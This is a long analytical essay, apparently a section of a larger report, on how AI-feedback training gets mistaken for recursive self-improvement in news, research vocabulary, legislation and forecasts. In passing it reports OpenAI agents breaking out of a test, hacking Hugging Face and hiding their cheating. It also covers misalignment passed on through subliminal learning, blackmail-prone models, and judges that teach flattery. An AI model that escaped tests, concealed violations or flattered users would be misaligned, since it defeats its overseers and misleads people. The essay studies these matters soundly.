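Its fourth paragraph takes the idea to an extreme, with "GPT-5 teaching GPT-6" and each new model teaching the next until the technology is smarter than people. It also mentions a blog post in which Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote about "recursive self-improvement". But in ReST-EM and self-rewarding training, a model learned from its own selected answers for two or three rounds, and neither experiment produced a new generation of model comparable to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6. OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, another linked project, is closer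 to one model teaching the next, since it uses a weaker model to train a stronger one.

Wong immediately writes that nobody is anywhere close to superintelligence, but gives the reasons later. In the ninth paragraph, Wong writes that the new research depends on "some sort of external check, separate from the AI itself", such as a mathematical answer or the result of a game. Rohan Taori, a computer scientist at Stanford, explains that in these cases the AI learns less from another AI than from scientific results or other established criteria.

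According to the tenth paragraph, in most research, training one language model on another's feedback "stops working after a few cycles". The second version of the model might improve, but the third or fourth levels off or gets worse. This was a good summary of the evidence in early 2024. It also fit a result that Meta's researchers reported later that year, in which ordinary self-rewarding barely improved the model in the fourth round.

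In the article, Stefano Soatto, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, compares initial training to putting a pat of butter in the middle of a slice of toast, and self-training to spreading the same butter more evenly. The toast tastes better, although there is no more butter on it. The comparison fits sharpening fairly well, but it fits less well when a program checks the answers, because each verdict adds information that the model did not have.

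The article therefore gives a fairly accurate picture to readers who finish it, but not to those who stop after the fourth paragraph. Scott Alexander's essay on Constitutional AI similarly opens with the worry that the method amounts to perpetual motion, then explains why it doesn't. Writers often introduce strange ideas this way, but readers who stop early miss the explanation.

### From self-training to automated research

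Later articles had more to describe because AI systems were by then doing research as well as producing training data. In August 2025, MIT Technology Review listed five ways AI was improving itself. The Atlantic returned to the subject in April 2026 and described the improvement as piecemeal rather than recursive, which was much more cautious than describing GPT-5 as teaching GPT-6.

In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* put two different projects under one headline. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild after you finish training them". The other project was OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher. A model that learns from its users might get better at their work without doing any AI research, while an automated researcher might design a better model without any change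 to its own weights.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, published in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch in June 2026, was clearer than the posts on social media. It distinguishes between agents that carry out requests from engineers, who organise and evaluate the work, and agents that manage the whole effort. It also reports that Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will continue to speed up software engineering while people keep control of model development.

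The same article is less convincing when it calls the potential for RSI "distant". That may be true of AI that runs the entire loop, but METR's later assessment suggests that RSI in the looser sense, where AI does part of the research and progress speeds up, had already begun at Anthropic. The article's description could therefore mislead readers who have the looser definition in mind, even if it is accurate under the stricter one.

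### The AP story and a rewrite

On 19 September 2026, the Associated Press published a long article on RSI. The same day, the Pakistani newspaper The News International published *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?*, a shorter article with the same structure and many of the same quotations, which makes the differences easy to find.

| | Associated Press | The News International |
|---|---|---|
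| How near it is | The prospect "appears ever closer to reality" | RSI "is now turning into a reality" |
| AI models teaching themselves | A prospect | Something models have "started" doing |
| What RSI means | Models "find ways to improve themselves and build their successor" | The same words, plus "with little to no human intervention" |
| Anthony Aguirre's definition | The reporters' paraphrase | The paraphrase, in quotation marks |
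| John Thickstun's view that a modest kind of RSI is years old | Included | Left out |
| Claude's lead role in 26% of Anthropic's model research | Under human supervision | Under human supervision |

The first change is the most important because something can come closer for years without arriving, whereas "turning into a reality" means that it has begun. The second version also drops "the prospect of", so it presents a possibility as an event.

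The added phrase about human intervention makes the article contradict itself. Two paragraphs later, The News International reports that some companies count any AI feedback as RSI, which would include methods where people do most of the work. It then cites Claude's supervised research as evidence of current progress, though that research would not qualify under the definition at the top of the article.

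Leaving out Thickstun also leaves readers without an ordinary example of RSI to compare with the fear of a runaway superintelligence. In the AP article, Thickstun points to the code that models write for their successors and says that earlier attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

The News International's rewrite changed the meaning considerably, even though it kept most of the facts, including the disagreement over definitions, the human supervision and a plain statement that models are not yet fully autonomous. It contains no error as serious as the one in the newsletter *Self-Learning AI Is Here*, which said that SEAL let AI improve itself "without human intervention".

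### Names that leave out the judge

Some of the shift starts with the names researchers give their methods. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized sloppy thinking in AI research in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. According to a blog post by Paine (2009), McDermott ridiculed three mistakes that he admitted making himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a label that describes what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does.

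*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's point that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

The same exercise works on the "self-" methods. Without their names, they look like this:

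| Name | What the model does | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Scores its own answers | The scoring rules and the first examples of good judging |
| Self-taught evaluator | Writes explanations for its verdicts | The correct verdicts, known from how the researchers made each pair |
| Self-principled critique tuning | Writes the principles for a judgment | The known verdicts that reward or penalise it |
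| Self-edit, in SEAL | Writes notes to train on | The questions and answers that show which notes helped |

In each case, "self" accurately describes the middle column, but improvement depends just as much on the last one. Chen and colleagues include this in their definition, in which a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". They call the dependence on an evaluator the source of every failure they discuss under self-evaluation. Readers can't tell from a name such as "self-rewarding" who wrote the rules for the reward.

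Chen and colleagues therefore sort methods by who validates the result. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal may guide the changes while people audit the outcome and control its release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Having "self-" in a method's name doesn't show which arrangement it uses.

Researchers can reasonably defend the prefix "self" as a short way to distinguish a model that learns from its own output from one that learns from a stronger model. Lee and colleagues used "self-improvement" in this strict sense.

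Mitchell considers the same defence for words such as "read" and "understand". She answers that shorthand can mislead the public and journalists, and can shape how experts think without their noticing. Her evidence is a set of examples, such as an IBM executive's claim that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. Chen and colleagues likewise studied papers rather than readers. Both argue plausibly that the vocabulary causes confusion, but neither measured how much.

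Benchmarks can have wishful names too. Mitchell describes how good scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset led to headlines that AI had beaten people at question answering, when it had beaten them on one restricted test. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, but a benchmark's name still suggests a broader ability than its questions measure.

A recent example is OpenAI's "RSI Index", which the company describes as a measure of abilities that lead towards RSI. Its tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up the programs that run on AI chips, and running machine learning experiments. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to RSI for general readers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5.

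Huxiu warns against reading 57.9% as a sign that RSI is more than half finished, or as a pass rate, because OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The rise of 16.2 points is probably good evidence that the newer model is more useful in AI research, but the index does not test whether a system that GPT-5.6 has improved would be better at making the next improvement.

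### How lists and summaries change a claim

Bouchard's practitioner blog post *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You* presents several systems as a single line of progress, and listing them together makes them look like examples of the same thing. The list runs from FunSearch, which found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics, through self-rewarding models and self-taught evaluators to Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which tries to automate research from the idea to the written paper. Bouchard argues that better evaluators strengthen every loop that depends on them.

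This connection between the methods is real, and it is the best reason for putting them in one story. But it holds only if the improved evaluator is better at the task it would do in the next loop. The Self-Taught Evaluator improved far more on one test of judging than on another. Nobody had used it to run the AI Scientist, so the line joins four separate results rather than four stages of one system's development.

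Mitchell discusses an older name for this error, the "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied to claims that any advance in AI, however small, is a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The comparison is funny, but it doesn't show whether a particular list is misleading. Some first steps do lead to larger ones. Code completion looked like a modest entry when Woodside included it in 2022, and coding agents have since become central to how Anthropic develops its models. Revising a single answer has led to much less that could be called recursive. The difference is whether the improvement contributes to the work of making the next system, which a date and a one-line description don't show.

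Summaries also drop the words that limit a claim. The abstract of the Constitutional AI paper limits its claim to training without human labels of harmful outputs. Shortening this to "without human labels" makes it false, because people supplied the labels for helpfulness. Shortening it further to "without humans" makes it false in several more ways, though all three versions sound like the same finding.

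Sceptical writers can also leave out qualifications. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) explains well how people see models writing training data, ranking outputs and helping to debug training code, and infer that recursive self-improvement is under way. Pickering replies that people still choose the objectives and check the data, which is a fair objection to claims about autonomy today. But Pickering also rejects the inference that the models' role "will become" autonomous self-improvement, and the present division of labour doesn't show how long people will keep choosing the objectives and checking the data.

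### Commercial motives

Companies and investors have reasons to prefer the stronger term, recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company that might soon have AI building better AI is worth more to investors than one with a good method for ranking answers. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that after Anthropic's essay made RSI a popular subject, Sakana AI launched an "RSI Lab" and the analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups working on RSI. Salvaggio discussed the term in November, in the week that Anthropic planned to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

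A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is exaggerated. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The essay's definition of RSI is among the strictest in use, and Anthropic said nothing had met it. If the company had only wanted to claim RSI as an achievement, a looser definition would have made that easier.

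People who play down recursive self-improvement have interests too. DeepLearning.AI sells courses in AI, and its article ends by arguing against a pause in AI research. The article's criticism of Anthropic may still be right. Comparing the wording with the evidence is a useful check on both sides, and researchers have done this systematically for health news.

### What research on exaggeration has found

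The largest of these comparisons is Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers and 668 news stories about the same research, and looked for claims that went further than the paper.

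They counted three kinds of exaggeration in stories: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, applying results from animals or cells to people, and turning a correlation into a cause, such as changing "drinking wine is associated with cancer" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
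|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the press release did not. The odds of exaggeration in the news were therefore about 20 times higher (4.3 compared with 0.22). Most of the exaggeration the researchers found in the news was already in the press release.

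This association leaves some doubt about the cause. Journalists may have copied the press releases, but some studies may also be easy for anyone writing about them to overstate. A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of press releases with exaggerated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had received wide publicity. The share of news stories with such claims also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the fall in press releases may have had other causes.

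Exaggeration also seems to bring little extra news coverage. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of those with exaggerated claims received coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. If the same is true of AI, a researcher could write "the model scores its own answers using our rules" and lose few readers.

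The method would be harder to apply to AI. Sumner and colleagues treated the scientific paper as the baseline, so they did not count exaggeration within papers. Papers on AI feedback often use "self-improvement" in the title or abstract, so a journalist who repeats the term has not exaggerated beyond the paper. When a company announces results in an essay on its own website, that essay is both the paper and the press release.

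Studies of AI news have instead measured how positive or excited the coverage is. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained no hype, and complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

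Articles were mainly positive far more often when journalists cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion (71%) than when they cited nobody with a stake (12%). Part of this gap may come from the choice of subject, since an article about a new product is more likely both to quote its makers and to be favourable. Vicsek and colleagues also found that hype was usually confined to one or two sentences connected to people from the industry.

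Industry has also often set the subject of AI news coverage. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Another study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covered newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises the finding as a tone of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. The phrase "now turning into a reality" has that tone, whereas Anthropic's essay says that RSI is not inevitable.

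These studies cover AI or health news in general, and the AI studies cover years before RSI became a popular subject, so they can't show how often journalists or practitioners mistake AI feedback for RSI. Nor can the articles and lists in this section, which are individual cases, some of them notable for their wording. They do show that the meaning changes in papers and practitioners' writing as well as in the press, and that it sometimes changes back. To find out how common this is, researchers could take a set of papers on AI feedback, collect everything written about each one, and count the accurate stories as well as the inaccurate ones.

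## Effects on how people see the risks

A reader who takes AI feedback for recursive self-improvement (RSI) can come away too alarmed, too reassured, or worried about the wrong thing.

GZERO Media's article calling Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator "maybe" dystopian is an example of alarm at a routine method. Meta trained a judge model against known verdicts, and its gains were already levelling off, so running the procedure for longer would not have made it dangerous.

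Some reports don't name the method, so readers can't tell whether it is routine. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* opens with Meta's AI systems "improving themselves without human input". In the milder sentences it then quotes, Mark Zuckerberg wrote of "glimpses" of systems improving themselves, called the improvement slow, and did not mention human input. The improvement could have been in a judge, a set of training data or code written by an agent, and these would justify different levels of concern. In June 2025, Fortune likewise introduced Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" by saying that new research suggested he might be right.

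The opposite mistake is to conclude that RSI is a myth because one method stalls. Matt Heusser makes this mistake with model collapse in his photocopier argument. The premise is often partly true, but the conclusion follows only if every way for AI to improve AI works like self-training, and agents that run experiments work differently. Someone who learned in early 2024 that self-training soon levels off and then stopped thinking about RSI would have been unprepared for METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

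The argument over RSI can also draw attention away from the method's own risks. The Self-Taught Evaluator improved a lot on one test of judging but hardly at all in how often it agreed with people about conversations. This gap matters to anyone using a chatbot trained by that judge, because the judge may have learned little about what people want. Readers focused on whether the judge is a step towards runaway AI are less likely to ask about the gap.

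### Do the words change what people think?

There is some experimental evidence that names matter. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues described automated decision-making systems to people under different names. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The researchers suggest that people who know little about how a system works have to rely on whatever stands out in the description, including the name.

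Human-like wording seems to affect trust in AI less than one might expect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 954 people to read one of two versions of descriptions of invented AI products. One version used human-like language, such as presenting the system as thinking or acting on its own, and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language. Trust depended more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like language.

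A result like this can't rule out a small effect. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answer yes in the two groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. By this formula, 954 people in two equal groups would reliably reveal a difference of about nine percentage points but could easily miss one of three.

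Neither experiment tested the phrases "self-improving" or "trains itself". Researchers could test them fairly cheaply by describing the same method to one group as "an AI that trains itself" and to another as "a model that scores its own answers using rules people wrote", then asking both groups how much control people keep and how worried people should be. Detecting a rise in the share of worried respondents from 50% to 60% would take about 380 people per group, and detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560.

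### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics often argue that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more.

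*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats this as evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which one worry pushes out another in a person's mind. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Both could be right, because a person can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money.

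*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the distraction argument, including the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led more people to worry about existential risk. It still accepts that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

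The headline experiments probably apply less to AI feedback, because they measured whether familiar worries shrank. Few people already worry about biased AI judges, so an article on recursive self-improvement is more likely to leave the subject out than to displace an existing worry.

### What the autumn 2026 polls show

Americans were concerned about AI in autumn 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. It includes a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

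These polls don't show what caused the concern. Loose talk of self-improving AI may have contributed, but actual events may have too. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Someone who heard about that attack could reasonably worry about AI without having read about RSI. The 73% figure also doesn't show that most people misunderstand the risk, because people can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

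### Errors that more data won't fix

AI feedback has risks whether or not it ever contributes to recursive self-improvement. For example, training copies an AI judge's errors into every model the judge helps train.

Suppose human raters choose the better of two answers 70% of the time and make their mistakes at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the better answer. The mistakes shrink the gap but don't reverse it. Now suppose an AI judge is right 95% of the time, and all its mistakes come from preferring whichever answer flatters the user. The reward model learns to reward flattery, and it learns this more reliably as more comparisons are collected. The judge is much more accurate than the raters, yet it could train a worse assistant. If a company uses the same judge for a whole family of models, they may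 all learn to flatter.

Another risk is that people read less of the training data. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, $10,000 buys about 15,000 human comparisons or 167,000 AI ones. But human workers also notice problems they weren't asked to look for. Zhang's small model learned to repeat itself from revisions that ended in strings of emojis, which a person would probably have spotted within minutes.

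Developers can catch a problem like that without reading everything, as long as the fault is visible. If 1% of examples have the fault, a person who reads 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any answer that wasn't just a short list of numbers in the right format. The researchers then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

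When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A student trained on numbers from a model that had not been given the owl instruction showed no such change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the same set-up with a teacher "obsessed with cats". That student sometimes also copied the teacher's manner, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

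A love of owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment using as the teacher a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, and some of these answers recommended violence. Students of normal teachers gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time.

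In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that a separate model judged to be harmless. The student still picked up the bad behaviour. STaR filters its data in a similar way, so training can be unsafe even when an answer key ensures that the mathematics is right.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why, and a simplified version of it is short. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on some unrelated input. That step changes the student's weights by about

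η JᵀJΔ

where J describes how the model's output on that input changes when its weights change, and η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student's update partly agrees with the teacher's change or, at worst, is neutral to it. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

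The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, which is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This follow-up study used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If LoRA is the cause, training that updates all of a model's weights may carry much less of this risk. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in a small image network without it. The student imitated its teacher's outputs on images of random noise, and although those outputs had no connection with digits, it learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits.

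Self-training and the revision phase of Constitutional AI best fit the conditions for subliminal learning, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it are usually closely related. RLAIF differs because the trained model writes its own answers and receives only the judge's preferences, a setup these experiments did not test. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write its advice data because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to blackmail, and the risk of subliminal learning makes that a sensible precaution.

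None of this requires a model to get better at building models. A company could train a model on AI feedback only once and still pass a hidden trait on to it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Lawmakers who write about self-improving AI have to decide which process they mean. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill aims to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" and to pause advanced AI development until federal testing and oversight are in place, according to *Press Releases* from Casar's office. The ban would be permanent and the pause temporary, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders's office.

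*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance on a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the first kind as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", which sounds more distant because it leaves out systems that only match people.

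The same article shows that this vocabulary is unstable. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to outlaw superintelligence, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He wanted the United States to win the race for it.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call mentions three others: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.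 The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the leading companies' models already have the first trait. Its strongest evidence is the sponsors' statement in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also supports this view, citing Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is now done by AI systems with only high-level supervision.

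The sponsors might not see this as an objection. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced" when their leaders acknowledge losing control, so stopping the most advanced current systems may be part of the aim. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The dispute is mainly about which systems the bill would pause, and the first trait doesn't clearly identify them.

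### Would the bill cover an RLAIF pipeline?

The precursor list describes what a system can do, so the bill would not ban RLAIF by name. The first trait might still cover it, depending on how one reads "automate". An AI judge automates the comparison of answers, which is one step in developing a model, so a literal reader could say the trait applies.

That reading seems strained, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, and an AI judge doesn't choose a research question, design an experiment or interpret the result. Nor would an AI judge "greatly accelerate" the process. If comparing answers takes up 5% of the work of building a model and an AI judge makes it ten times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole job goes about 5% faster.

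The trait about a system modifying its own functions is harder to apply. In ordinary RLAIF, people write and start the training program that changes the model's weights. In self-rewarding training, the model's scores determine how its weights change, and in SEAL the model also chooses some of the training settings. A court could decide that such a system modifies its own functions, even though a person starts every run.

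Under this bill, a model's abilities matter more than how developers trained it. An 8-billion-weight chatbot trained with RLAIF probably isn't capable enough to automate AI research, while a leading coding agent might be, even if its developers had never used an AI judge. The pause would stop companies from building advanced new models by any method, including RLAIF.

Unclear wording matters here because, as Reason points out, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A developer who suspects that a training method might be covered but uses it anyway could be taking a legal risk.

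### "Ban RSI"

In November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which doesn't define RSI.

A narrower bill would depend almost entirely on that definition. The meanings in current use would ban very different things.

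| If the law defined RSI as | Would it ban AI feedback? | Would it ban today's research agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI feedback on model improvement | Yes | Yes |
| AI doing some share of AI research | Arguably, since judging answers is a small share | Yes |
| AI speeding up progress beyond a set rate | Probably not | It depends on the rate and how regulators measure it |
| AI designing and developing its successor fully autonomously | No | No |

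A law using the first definition would ban the training method behind nearly every chatbot, probably including RLHF, while one using the last would ban nothing that exists. Casar's timing suggests concern about the accelerating research that METR measured, which is closest to the third definition. Researchers disagree about whether there is a natural point on that continuum to call RSI, but legislators could choose one anyway, as they do with speed limits.

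Another bill avoids most of this difficulty. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in 2026 by Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, has provisions about AI systems that carry out AI research. Its title is broader and could cover every method with "self-" in its name. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides also warns against letting "machines train machines", which developers have done since they began using reward models.

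The bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Its evaluators would test for that ability before a model's release and could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work was completed without human review. An RLAIF pipeline would barely affect the results of the autonomous research tests, but it might count toward the estimates of unreviewed work, where the loss of oversight is a real concern. Because the bill requires monitoring rather than a ban, a mistake about what counts as self-improvement would do less harm.

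### Where the companies draw the line

AI companies have had to define similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take when a model becomes capable enough. They revise these documents often, so the wording below comes from particular versions.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
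| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher (2025 version) | AI dramatically accelerates progress, which Cotra summarises as twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much |

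A company could use AI feedback in every training run without reaching any of these thresholds, because the thresholds measure how much research a model can do or how much faster progress has become.

OpenAI's framework places its thresholds under the heading "AI Self-improvement" and equates recursive self-improvement (RSI) with fully automated AI research. It commits OpenAI to halt development at the higher threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company has since reported "early signs" of RSI, but in a much looser sense. A reader who assumed that the term meant the same thing in the framework and the report could conclude that OpenAI was close to having to halt development.

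OpenAI's higher threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's requires roughly a doubling from a different baseline. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, 1.9 times, is close to Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. The same acceleration could therefore count as dramatic at one company but fall below another's highest level. The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't give a number, baseline or minimum duration for "greatly accelerate", so a prosecutor and a company could each choose their own.

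## Effects on forecasts

Forecasts are numbers, which makes it fairly easy to calculate what a misreading of AI feedback does to them.

### Treating a one-time saving as faster growth

Suppose again that labelling answers takes up 5% of the work of building each new model. Handing all of it to an AI judge saves at most 5% of the time, so a generation that used to take 12 months now takes at least 11.4. The next generation takes just as long, because there is no labelling work left to automate.

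A forecaster who has heard that the AI is "improving itself" might apply the saving again to every generation, which gives 11.4 months, then 10.8, then 10.3. The time needed for all future generations is then

12 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 12 × 19 = 228 months

In this forecast, the company builds infinitely many generations in 19 years. That is an intelligence explosion, even though the company's only change was to stop paying for labels. If the saving is counted only once, the company finishes its twentieth generation in the same 19 years.

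The 5% covers only the time saved on the same work. With cheaper labels, the company might also collect many more and train a better model, but such gains have tended to level off.

Good forecasters try to correct for one-time jumps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. Its simplest method extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 in another seven months later, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. But the later survey came after Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo's own estimate was five months.

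Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026 and guessed that full automation of coding would correspond to about 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. Full automation would arrive in spring 2027 with a doubling time of two months, in November 2027 with 3.5 months, and in spring 2028 with five months. Treating one unusually good model as the trend would have made the forecast date half a year earlier.

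In November, forecasters disagreed about a larger jump. OpenAI had published the log-perplexity (lower is better) of 13 models on code from its own codebase that they had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

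In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong forum commenter gw suggested that this was mostly catching up. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing power it already had. The commenter doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

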